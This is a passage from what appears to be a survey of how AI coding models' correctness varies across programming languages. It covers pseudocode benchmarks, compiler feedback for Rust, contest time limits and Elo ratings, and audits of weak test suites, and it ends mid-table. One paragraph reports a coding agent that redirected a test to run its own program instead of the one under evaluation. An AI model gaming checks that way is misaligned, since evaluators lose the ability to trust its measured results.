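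The pseudocode in PseudoEval comes from popular solutions by LeetCode users, which were checked to confirm that LeetCode still accepted them. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each one without types or features specific to one language. A survey by Jiang and colleagues says PseudoEval guides models to generate pseudocode, but the models under test receive it ready-made.

One of the problems gives a list of numbers and a target k. In each step, the program may lower all copies of the largest number to a smaller value, as long as it doesn't go below the next largest number. The task is to find the fewest steps that make every number equal to k. If any number is below k, the task is impossible. Otherwise, the answer is the number of different values above k, which is 4 for the list 9, 7, 5, 3 and k = 1. LeetCode labels the problem easy, but all the models failed it when they had only the statement. With the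 pseudocode, models could write a correct program in all three languages.

These are the average pass@1 rates on the 333 problems available in all three languages:

| | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the problem statement | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| From pseudocode | 75% | 66% | 46% |

Pseudocode helps models in every language, so many failures come from not finding a method. It helps least in Rust, where models given pseudocode still fail more than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in Python. Pseudocode widens the gap between the two languages from 10 to 29 points, since models that have only the problem statement often fail before Rust's rules matter.

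The gap between Python and Rust is smaller for stronger models. With pseudocode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 91% in Python and 75% in Rust, while the much smaller Phi-3.5 scored 51% and 10%.

Some of the remaining failures come from types rather than Rust's ownership rules. The pseudocode leaves out types, so a Rust program has to add more information than a Python program does. In one example, the pseudocode moves backwards through a list and stops when the position is below zero. In Python, the position becomes −1 and the loop ends. Rust normally stores list positions in a type that can't be negative, so subtracting 1 from 0 either stops the program or produces a huge number, depending on the build. Only Qwen2.5-Coder 32B avoided this, by converting the position to a type that allows negative numbers.

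The results also depend on who writes the pseudocode. On a sample of 55 C++ problems, models averaged 62% with pseudocode from DeepSeek-R1 and 53% with pseudocode from experienced programmers. That difference is as large as the gap between Python and C++ in the table above.

For the same 55 problems, Wu and colleagues report how many C++ programs compiled. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how the share of compile errors falls as models improve:

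| Model, using DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode | Compiled | Passed all tests | Compile errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 98% | 81% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 91% | 65% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 33% | 46% |

Even the 3-billion-parameter model had a smaller share of compile errors than the average in Arefin's study. The pseudocode may have helped the programs compile, and Arefin's study also covers languages other than C++.

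However, the pass rates without pseudocode also differ widely between the two studies. Weighted to match Arefin's mix of easy, medium and hard problems, Wu and colleagues' rates for Phi-4 would average 26% to 33%, depending on the language, compared with the 10.3% Arefin reports. Wu and colleagues used LiveCodeBench's tests, which may be easier to pass than LeetCode's own, but their problems were also newer. Arefin's harness therefore probably rejected many programs for reasons unrelated to the models' problem-solving ability.

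### Why pass@k doesn't measure learning from feedback

An assistant that can compile and run its code may repair a failed program. Pass@k doesn't describe this process, because its formula assumes independent attempts. With feedback, each later program depends on the errors in the earlier ones, so it can't count as a first attempt.

The success rate after two attempts is p + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of problems solved on the first attempt and q is the share of first-attempt failures fixed on the second. A useful error message can raise q, but q will be low if the model repeats its mistakes.

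A rise in the number of problems solved after feedback doesn't prove that the feedback helped, because a second attempt without feedback also solves more problems. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of solving each of 50 problems and a 20% chance of solving each of another 50. On average, its first attempts solve 50 of the 100, and an independent second attempt at the failures solves 16 more, 8 from each group. If a study of this model found that feedback raised the total from 50 to 66, it would show no benefit beyond that of the extra attempt.

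*The End of an Era* (2023), an early study, shows why this control matters. It gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, 60 random LeetCode problems in Python, 20 at each difficulty level. After each failure, the researchers pasted in LeetCode's error message or the failing test case, up to five times. The number of solved problems rose from 40 (67%) to 47 (78%).

In Tian and colleagues' tests of the same model, five independent attempts without feedback raised the rate from 73% to 88%. They used different problems, so this doesn't show that feedback was harmful, but it also gives no reason to credit the seven extra solutions to feedback rather than to the extra attempts.

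None of the programs in *The End of an Era* had a syntax error. Of the 119 incorrect programs from the feedback conversations, 93 had logic errors, 14 crashed and 12 ran out of time. A failing test case shows that the logic is wrong but not how to fix it.

A comparison of assistants that retry should hold constant the number of attempts, the information the assistant sees after a failure, and the cost. Any programmer can see compiler messages, but a contest judge may return only a verdict. Showing the assistant a hidden test makes the task easier and lets it write code for that case.

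### Aider's polyglot benchmark

The polyglot benchmark for Aider, a coding assistant that edits files, uses 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from Exercism, a site for learning programming. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails its first attempt sees the unit test results and may try once more. The model also has to return its changes in a format that Aider can apply, as Steel.dev explains, so a correct solution in the wrong format can fail.

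LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* ranks OpenAI's GPT-5 first with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 82.2% and OpenAI's o3 with 81.3%. These models date from 2025, and their scores combine all six languages, so they don't show how correctness differs between languages.

Separate scores for each language would be hard to interpret. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, the benchmark includes only exercises that at most three of seven leading models had solved. If those models were better at Python than at Rust, this rule would have removed more of the Python exercises. The remaining exercises would be hard in both languages, and much of the original gap in scores would be gone.

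The benchmark reports costs, which can differ greatly between models with similar scores. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives two examples from February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 64.9% of the exercises for $36.83, while a combination of DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.0% for $13.29. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved two more exercises but cost nearly three times as much, so the combination could have made more attempts on the same budget.

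Scoring faults can also look like differences between languages. Luu describes a comparison of coding agents in which one test looked for a program at a location that didn't exist. One agent linked that location to its own program, and later tests ran this program instead of the one they were supposed to check. The comparison's author drew conclusions about Rust from failures caused by this fault.

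### Repairing Rust programs with compiler messages

The most detailed recent test of compiler feedback is about Rust. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small command-line programs. The programs used library functions that had recently changed, so the models' training data might be out of date.

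Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the Rust programs did not compile. This fell to 20.7% when the researchers gave the model the compiler's messages and let it edit or rewrite its program, for up to 20 rounds on the translations and 15 on the other task. The rates for contest problems would probably be lower, because the researchers chose tasks on which Rust compile errors are frequent.

The share of programs that passed the unit tests also rose, from an average of 26% to 60%. These are the results for four of the models on the translation task, before and after compiler feedback. The last column is calculated from the other two:

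| Model | Compiled | Passed the tests | Passed, among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.2% → 92.5% | 32.0% → 61.0% | 66% → 66% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 53.9% → 96.1% | 35.5% → 61.0% | 66% → 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 35.5% → 86.8% | 23.2% → 54.8% | 65% → 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 14.5% → 64.0% | 8.3% → 30.3% | 57% → 47% |

Feedback roughly doubled the number of correct programs from the two strongest models, but a program that compiled was no more likely to be correct than before feedback. About a third of the larger models' programs that compiled still failed the tests.

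The study has no control in which models made the same number of attempts without seeing the messages, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. With feedback, generating a program took nearly four times as long on average.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also developed a way to find errors while the model is still writing. An ordinary compiler can't check half a program because it would report missing brackets and unfinished lines as errors. Their tool fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, closes the brackets and runs the ordinary Rust compiler. It gives the model only the errors in the code already written, and the model then starts again with this information.

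The tool reported half of the errors within 3 lines of their location, compared with 89 lines when the compiler had to wait for the complete file. Its reports averaged 5.5 messages instead of 13.8, because one early mistake had less chance to cause others. The average compile-error rate fell further, from 20.7% to 13.1%, with the same maximum number of attempts. The share of programs that passed the tests rose from 60% to 63%.

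Early messages helped some models more than others. Qwen 3.5 9B needed more than ten restarts on 41% of the tasks and often repeated the same faulty opening. Claude Opus 4.8 had no compile errors left on the programs with changed library functions.

*SafeTrans* (2025), a study of translation from C to Rust, found that many of the most frequent errors, including the borrowing errors E0502 and E0499, remained common after repeated compiler feedback. A program causes E0502 if, for example, it keeps a reference to the start of a message and then deletes that part of the message before using the reference. Keeping a copy instead of a reference fixes the error, but the model has to change a line earlier than the one that breaks the rule.

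*SafeTrans* then gave the models instructions and examples written for particular errors. With this help, several models repaired more than 80% of the cases in which a program used an unknown name, didn't give the compiler enough information to work out a type, or changed a variable declared as constant. For mismatched types, the average was about 55%. These figures count repaired errors, so they don't measure how many translations worked correctly.

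### Does compiler feedback close the language gap?

None of these studies tests a model on the same problems in both Python and Rust, with and without feedback, so none directly measures how much feedback narrows any gap between the two languages. They do show that current models can remove most Rust compile errors. If these errors cause most of a gap, feedback should close much of it.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking is a good candidate for an analysis of failed attempts, because it nearly closed its gap between Python and Rust in Multi-LCB when it had ten attempts. If its failed attempts are mainly compile errors, an agent could detect and repair them without seeing any hidden tests, but the compiler won't help if they are mainly wrong answers.

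Feedback could even put Rust ahead on some problems. In the height problem, the Rust compiler finds the mistake before the program runs. The Python program runs without an error message, so an agent has to test it on an example and notice that the answer should be 2, not 0.

Java's compiler catches neither this mistake nor the overflow in the summing problem, so compiler feedback would not help an agent with either program.

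## Contest judges, time limits and comparison with human contestants

Programming contests set time limits so that slow algorithms fail. Most contestants write in C++, so organisers usually choose limits that suit it, which puts Python at a disadvantage. Contests also rank contestants, which lets researchers compare AI systems with people. But a rank depends on the contest's rules about attempts and penalties, which a correctness rate doesn't reflect.

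### A hundred million steps in two seconds

Suppose a problem gives the positions of 14,000 stars and asks how many pairs are closer together than a certain distance. A simple program checks all of the roughly 98 million pairs. If each check takes 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in C++ and 100 nanoseconds in standard Python, the program takes about 0.2 seconds in C++ and about 10 seconds in Python. With a two-second limit, the judge accepts the C++ program and rejects the Python one, although both use the same method.

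At these speeds, a shared limit matters only for some problems:

| Steps needed | C++ | Python | Within two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.02 s | 1 s | both |
| 100 million | 0.2 s | 10 s | only C++ |
| 10 billion | 20 s | 1,000 s | neither |

The real difference can be larger than the factor of 50 assumed here. *Behind Python* (2026) compares six languages on five machine-learning programs. Python took 149 times as long as C on one program and 463 times as long on another (332 seconds compared with 0.7). C++ was as fast as C, and Rust was 9% slower on average, so a time limit that suits C++ normally suits Rust too. The comparison does not include Java.

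Many contest problems need far fewer steps. One problem in *Idea First, Code Later*, the set of 83 university-style contest problems, requires a new seating plan for up to 400,000 students within one second. The expert's method goes through the line of students once, which Python can probably do in a few tenths of a second.

The tests also have to be large enough for speed to matter. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested Python programs only on public test cases and recorded almost no timeouts, which the paper attributes partly to the small tests. A benchmark with small tests can therefore hide Python's speed disadvantage even if it keeps the original time limit.

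### Adjusting the judge for slower languages

A judge can give Python more time. The Python program for the star problem would pass with a limit of 20 seconds. But no single multiplier is fair to every program, because Python's slowdown varies so much. Some Python programs do most of their computation in NumPy, a library written largely in C. In 20 seconds, such a program could run several billion steps, using a method that would be too slow in C++ with a two-second limit.

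Another option is PyPy, a version of Python that translates frequently repeated loops into machine code while the program runs. It is often ten or more times faster than standard Python on simple loops, which could bring the star program under two seconds. It helps less when most of the running time is spent outside such loops, and libraries such as NumPy may be slow or missing. Codeforces offers both versions, so a study that tests Python programs there should report which one was used.

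A benchmark can also set one generous limit for every language, as Multi-LCB does with six seconds. At the speeds assumed above, Python still fails the star problem, while a C++ program can use three times as many steps as before. This makes the efficiency test easier in C++ without fully removing Python's disadvantage.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, gave Python and Java more time on a set of interactive problems. In these, the program does not receive all the data at the start. It has to ask the judge questions, such as how many zeros part of a hidden list contains, and it may ask only a limited number. These are pass@1 rates when the prompt included sample code for communicating with the judge:

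| Model | C++ | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 31.9% | 28.9% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.4% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 298 problems with one program each, so GPT-5.2 solved only four more problems in C++ than in Python or Java. Without the sample code, DeepSeek-V3.2's Python rate was 6.0%, because a detail of input and output left more of its programs stuck waiting for the judge.

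Li and colleagues did not report how the same Python programs did under the original limits, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped.

### Rating a model on Codeforces

*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) used the contest site Codeforces to judge programs written by 33 models. A bot submitted the programs for 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, so they were judged with the same hidden tests, machines and time limits as people's programs.

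Codeforces can also judge problems with several right answers. For example, in one problem both "abb" and "acc" are correct for the input "abc", so a benchmark that compares the output with a single stored answer would reject some correct programs. In a random sample of 100 problems, Quan and colleagues found 30 that needed a special checking program for this reason.

Each model had up to eight attempts per problem. The models received penalty points for failed attempts before a success, as people do, but no penalty for time. Quan and colleagues then placed each model on the contest's final scoreboard and converted its rank into an Elo rating, a measure of skill that originated in chess.

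Under the Elo system, the chance that a person with rating rᵢ finishes ahead of a model with rating r is:

1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side a chance of about 91%. Adding up these chances for all n people in the contest gives the number expected to finish ahead of the model. The model's rating is the value of r that makes this sum equal its actual rank, m:

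m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

In this invented contest with 1,000 people, a model that finishes 418th gets a rating of 1,200:

| People | Their rating | Chance of beating a model rated 1,200 | Expected number ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | 9% | 36 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 50% | 200 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 91% | 182 |

Strictly, a model in 418th place has 417 people ahead of it, but the difference between 417 and 418 hardly matters in a contest this large. The sum always falls as r rises, so a computer can find the right value of r by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

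If one more solved problem lifts the model to 200th place, its rating rises to about 1,490. Actual ratings also vary between contests, with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points for most models. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of contests.

The paper describes Codeforces' own system as moving a person's rating halfway towards their latest result after each contest. The variance of such a rating approaches a third of the variance of a single result, not the full variance, as the paper states. If s² is the variance of one result, the rating's variance V must satisfy V = V/4 + s²/4, so V = s²/3. If results have a standard deviation of 400 points per contest, the standard deviation is about 230 points for a Codeforces rating and 54 points for the average over 54 contests.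 The average is still much more precise, though by less than the paper implies.

OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1,578, which put it ahead of about 89% of human participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 710 and GPT-4o got 668, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either rating. These models are now long out of date.

### How the rules affect a rating

Elo ratings from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the order in which a model's programs are submitted. A model that writes one correct and seven incorrect programs gets no penalty if the correct one is submitted first, but seven penalties if it is submitted last. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that changing the order could shift the same model's rating in the same contest by up to 394 points. Two runs of DeepSeek v3.1 in one contest differed by 1,348 points.

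*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) estimates a model's rating from the difficulty of each problem instead of from the scoreboard. Codeforces gives a problem a difficulty of 1,600 if a contestant rated 1,600 has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. Under the Elo formula, a model rated 1,200 would have a 9% chance. The estimated rating is the one that best fits both the model's solved and failed problems and a prior assumption about which ratings are likely.

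This removes the penalties for failed attempts, but the difficulty ratings still come from people working under a time limit. A problem may be rated difficult because it takes a long time to code, which is much less of an obstacle for a model.

Quan and colleagues tested several models in both C++ and Python, and every model got a higher rating in C++. When the prompt did not name a language, nearly all the models chose Python more than 95% of the time. Human contestants mostly used C++, which accounted for 201 of 250 randomly selected submissions. Someone who wants help with a contest problem is therefore better off asking for C++ explicitly, at least when the time limit is tight.

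Quan and colleagues attribute the gap to C++'s speed but do not report how many Python programs exceeded the time limit or whether they used PyPy to run them.

### Giving the model an expert's method

*Idea First, Code Later* (January 2026) separates finding an algorithm from programming it. It uses problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025, with the complete official tests. Each of 19 models attempted every problem once under each of three conditions: with only the problem statement, with an explanation of the method that the model had to write first and then follow, and with an explanation by one of the problem's setters or testers.

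These are pass@1 rates in C++ for five of the models, and the mean for all 19:

| Model | Problem only | Own explanation | Expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Mean of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

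Having models write an explanation first made no difference on average. DeepSeek-R1 solved 14 more problems this way, but GPT-OSS-120B solved 8 fewer. A model that must follow its plan exactly can't abandon it when the plan is wrong.

The experts' explanations helped much more, so many of the failures came from not finding the method. But on the hardest third of the problems, they raised the mean rate only from 8.0% to 16.5%. The paper takes the remaining failures as evidence that models have trouble turning a method into code. Some models may also have misunderstood the explanations, which assume the reader knows standard contest techniques. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own explanations than with the experts'.

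An experienced contestant checked 22 explanations written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found 15 of them correct. The seven incorrect explanations produced no accepted programs. Of the 15 C++ programs based on the correct ones, 12 passed, one crashed and two exceeded the time limit, so a correct method can still lead to a program that is too slow, even in C++.

Results on these problems were better in C++ than in Python for nearly all models and conditions, including those where the model was given an expert's explanation. Python's disadvantage therefore didn't come only from models failing to find a method.

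### Why Python leads on some benchmarks and C++ on others

The time limit can explain why C++ leads in contests, but not every result. On *OJBench* (2025), o4-mini, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in C++, while Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did much better in Python. If execution speed were the only cause, the Qwen models should also have done better in C++.

Training is a more likely explanation for the Qwen models. *OJBench* also includes two OlympicCoder models, which were trained on C++ solutions generated by the same teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and did slightly better in C++ than in Python. Models trained on the same teacher's solutions can therefore do better in different languages, depending on which solutions are used. Training may also explain the large Python leads of two Nemotron models and two small Qwen models in Multi-LCB.

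Speed isn't always the reason that only the C++ program succeeds. On the problems that Phi-4 solved only in C++, Souza and colleagues counted 12 timeouts, 18 wrong answers and 9 crashes among the failed Python programs. Some of the programs with wrong answers may also have been too slow, but at least some of the gap between the languages probably had other causes.

The results are therefore compatible. C++ tends to lead when strong models are tested on hard problems with time limits designed for C++. Python can lead when a model has had more training in it, when the problems need few steps, or when the judge bases the Python limit on other Python programs, as PROBE does. A study could measure the effect of the time limit directly by rerunning the timed-out Python programs with ten times the limit and counting how many pass.

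### Nvidia's system at the 2026 Olympiad

AI systems now outscore the best human contestants at some of the hardest contests. One is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students attempt six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks, some with smaller inputs or other simplifications, so a program can earn points without solving the whole problem.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system had the same time limit as the contestants, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and no internet access. However, the run was unofficial, the organisers did not supervise it, and the system used up to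 760 Nvidia GB300 processors.

After the contest, five runs with a simpler version of the method averaged 521.7 points, so the original result was not just one lucky run. Their scores ranged from 495.0, just short of the best human's score, to 545.8.

The simpler method has five rounds. In each, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The system discards those that do not compile, chooses ten that differ as much as possible and submits them. Before the next round, it shows the model some of the earlier programs and their scores on each subtask. In the contest, the final round used 1,000 programs, for a total of up to 1,800 per problem.

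The score counts the best result for each subtask, even if those results came from different programs. A score of 535.4 out of 600 therefore does not mean that 89% of the system's programs were correct, or even that it wrote a complete solution for 89% of the problems.

Ficek and colleagues also tested a smaller model on the IOI 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points:

| What the smaller model did | Points |
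|---|---|
| One program per problem, before contest training | 130 |
| One program per problem, after contest training | 291 |
| First round: ten submissions chosen from 200 programs | 361 |
| Five rounds: 50 submissions, with feedback between rounds | 468 |

Feedback accounts for only part of the rise from 291 to 468 points. The first 70 points came from writing 200 programs and submitting ten, before the model had seen any scores. The other 107 came from four more rounds, which provided feedback but also 40 more submissions. In a separate test without feedback, the best results from 200 programs added up to 461 points. This shows how much extra attempts can achieve, although it would have broken the contest's limit of 50 submissions.

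The kind of feedback may also affect how much a model improves. On the 12 problems of the ICPC 2025 World Finals, where the judge gives no partial credit, the smaller model solved an average of 8.6 problems after the first round and 9.4 at its best. Ficek and colleagues think a plain verdict gives the model less information than scores for each subtask. The model also had less room to improve, since it had already solved most of the problems.

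### OpenAI's system at the AtCoder final

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 included an exhibition match between an OpenAI system and the human finalists. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five, scoring the maximum of 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that there were two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved during the seven-hour contest.

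The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. The Decoder reports that the system had not solved the two hardest problems after two hours, despite several attempts, and needed about three hours to solve one of them.

AtCoder ranks contestants by points first and uses time only to break ties, adding five minutes for each incorrect attempt. The result therefore shows that the system could eventually solve all five problems, but not how often its first program was correct.

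### What these results mean for Java and Rust

Nvidia's system wrote C++. The prompts specified C++20, the 2020 version of the language, and the system ranked programs partly by whether they had the usual parts of a C++ program. The smaller model's training also rewarded it for correct C++ programs. Neither AtCoder's contest page nor the two news reports name the language OpenAI's system used.

A contest needs only one accepted program per problem, in any permitted language the contestant chooses. A system can win without writing any Java or Rust, so its score can't show whether it writes those languages as well as C++. Some of its skill at finding algorithms should help in any language, but it may write some languages better than others. In Multi-LCB, Nvidia's earlier OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B did well in Python but failed almost completely in Rust.

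## Audits of the measurement: weak tests and remembered problems

A high correctness rate can mislead in two ways. If the tests are too weak, the judge accepts incorrect programs. If the model's training data included the problems and their solutions, which researchers call contamination, the accepted programs may all be correct, but the model would do worse on new problems.

### How a wrong program passes and a right one fails

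*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bad program that is hard to catch. The problem describes a tree, in which every point except the root has one parent, and asks for the total distance from all points to the root. A simple program walks from each point up to the root and adds up the lengths.

In a random tree with 100,000 points, a typical point is only about a dozen steps from the root, so the program needs roughly a million steps. But if each point is attached to the one before it, the tree is a single long chain, and the program needs about five billion steps. A judge that tests only random trees will accept the program.

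Other programs, like the Java program with an `int` total in the summing problem, give wrong answers on rare inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program for removing neighbouring pairs from a list. The program passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on an input that an AI agent had constructed to expose such mistakes.

A judge can also reject a correct program. Many Codeforces problems have several valid answers, and a judge that compares the output with a single stored answer rejects the others. The judge instead needs a checker, a program that tests whether an answer meets the problem's conditions.

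A missing checker can affect languages differently. Python's dictionaries keep items in insertion order, while the order in Rust's standard hash map can change from run to run. If the stored answer came from a Python program, another Python program is more likely than a Rust program to match it by luck. Multi-LCB, the twelve-language benchmark, avoids this because it takes its problems from LiveCodeBench, which leaves out problems with several valid answers.

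Invalid tests also cause false rejections. Suppose a program must order tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on, and the input is guaranteed to have no circular dependencies. A test with a circular dependency has no correct answer, and a correct program may crash or loop forever on it.

### Correcting a rate for test errors

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of an assistant's programs, and 10% of wrong programs slip through. Let m be the measured rate, t the true rate and f the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts. The accepted programs are all the correct ones plus a fraction f of the wrong ones:

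m = t + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives:

t = (m − f) / (1 − f) = (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 66.7%

Out of 1,000 programs, 667 are correct and 333 are wrong. The judge accepts all the correct programs and about 33 of the wrong ones, or about 700 in total.

This formula assumes that the judge accepts every correct program. If it accepts only a share s of them, the formula becomes t = (m − f) / (s − f), where t is the true rate, m is the measured rate and f is the share of wrong programs accepted. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that its tests accept 89.4% of correct programs and reject 90.9% of wrong ones. With those tests, a measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 76%, because the judge wrongly rejects more programs than it wrongly accepts. Stricter tests therefore don't always make the measured rate more accurate.

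The false-acceptance rate also differs from the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the example, the judge accepts 10% of wrong programs, but only about 33 of the 700 accepted programs, or 4.8%, are wrong. Audits report both figures, but only the false-acceptance rate can be used as f in the formula.

### Audits of benchmark tests

Early benchmarks had few tests. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, accepted many wrong programs for this reason, as EvalPlus showed in 2023. EvalPlus generates more tests by varying and recombining the existing inputs.

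The problem was worse in competitive programming. He and colleagues report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong. If so, a reported pass rate of 10% on APPS would mean that only about 4% of the programs are correct. DeepMind's CodeContests, the collection used for its 2022 AlphaCode system, added tests by randomly changing existing inputs. He and colleagues report that 46% of the programs that pass these tests are too slow to pass human-written ones.

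Wang and colleagues audited CodeContests with programs that people had submitted to contest sites. They took up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected programs for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million in all, and ran them on the CodeContests tests. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Wang and colleagues found two main causes, invalid tests and missing checkers. Only 67% of the 1.18 million generated tests met the conditions in the problem statements. *CodeHacker* (2026) later reported 71% for a sample of 2,000 problems.

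CodeContests+ replaces the original CodeContests tests. It uses one AI agent to write a program that generates tests and a second to write a program that checks whether each test is valid. It also has an output checker for every problem. About twice as many problems as before have tests that accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. *CodeContests-O* reports that the original tests rejected 81.5% of wrong programs and the largest version of CodeContests+ rejected 89.4%. A false-acceptance rate of 10% is therefore realistic for a carefully built public benchmark.

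The rate also depends on who wrote the programs. He and colleagues had three models write ten programs each for 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces, and used the official tests or verdicts to find out which were correct. They also tested human-written Python programs for 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives the share of programs accepted by each of three test sets that were correct. TACO is another public collection, and HardTests is He and colleagues' own.

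| Programs by | Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | easiest level | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | hardest levels | 18% | 11% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | easiest level | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | hardest levels | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| People | easiest level | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| People | hardest levels | 62% | 57% | 64% |

On the hardest problems, about nine in ten of the small model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. This can happen even with fairly good tests. If only 1% of a model's programs are correct and 10% of the wrong ones pass, about 11% of all its programs pass, and most of those are wrong. Weak tests therefore inflate the scores of weak models most, which makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

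Models also make mistakes that small tests tend to miss. In this study, 30% of the models' wrong programs ran out of time, compared with 15% of people's wrong programs. An audit that uses only human programs, like the one by Wang and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how many wrong AI-written programs pass the tests.

Extra tests can be wrong as well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined all 2,821 cases in one experiment where a model's program passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. Some of the stricter tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or expected a different convention for the output. As the researchers refined their rules for judging these cases, the share of programs they counted as truly wrong fell from 69% to 48%. So the drop in a model's score when tests are added is an unreliable count of the wrong programs that passed the original tests.

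*AetherCode* (2025) combined generated tests with work by experts and classified every program in its collection correctly. That result is better than any of the others, but new programs can contain mistakes that no program in the collection had.

### Wrong programs that AtCoder accepted

Most of these audits assume the official judge's verdict is correct. Li and colleagues, for example, built an offline judge for their interactive problems and required it to match the official verdict on 15 accepted and 15 rejected human programs per problem. If the official judge had wrongly accepted one of these programs, the offline judge had to accept it too.

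In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked AtCoder's official verdicts on 20,375 C++ programs it had accepted for 106 problems. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. It received the problem statement and one correct solution, but none of AtCoder's tests and none of the other programs. A separate program checked that each input was valid, and the expected output was the one that a majority of eight accepted programs produced.

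This flagged 729 programs that had passed AtCoder's tests but repeatedly failed at least one of the agent's. Xie and colleagues then checked whether the expected outputs were right. For 125 programs, most of a larger sample of 80 accepted programs gave the same output as the flagged program, so they no longer counted it as wrong. Another 15 differed from the expected output only in rounding. The remaining 589 programs, 2.9% of the total, were wrong and came from 74 of the 106 problems.

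Four other agents did the same job, and together the five found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. No single agent found more than 597 of them, so a sixth would probably have found some that the five missed. AtCoder's own tests were still slightly better than any agent's at catching the wrong programs that AtCoder had rejected.

These figures are shares of accepted programs, so they can't be used directly in the correction formula. If AtCoder accepts half of all submissions and 2.9% of the accepted ones are wrong, its false-acceptance rate is about 3%. If it accepts 90% of submissions, the same 2.9% gives a rate of 21%.

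Xie and colleagues also collected AI-written programs for 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026. Of the 596 programs that compiled and passed the printed examples, at least 63 (11%) contained errors in logic, not counting programs that were only too slow. An agent that tests its code only on the examples would have submitted all 63.

### Can weak tests create a language gap?

The same tests can miss more mistakes in one language than in another. In the summing problem, weak tests raise Java's score because they miss an overflow that can't happen in Python. Small tests help Python most, because a slow program can finish them within the time limit. Weak tests raise Rust's score less, because a program that doesn't compile always fails. If 40 of 100 wrong Rust programs fail to compile and the tests miss 10% of the rest, the false-acceptance rate in Rust is 6%.

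Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, measured such a difference. They collected programs by three DeepSeek models and found that the CodeContests tests accepted 7% of the wrong programs in C and C++ and 17% of those in Python 3. This invented example shows what false-acceptance rates of 7% and 17% would do to a comparison:

| Correct in C++ | Correct in Python | Accepted in C++ | Accepted in Python |
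|---|---|---|---|
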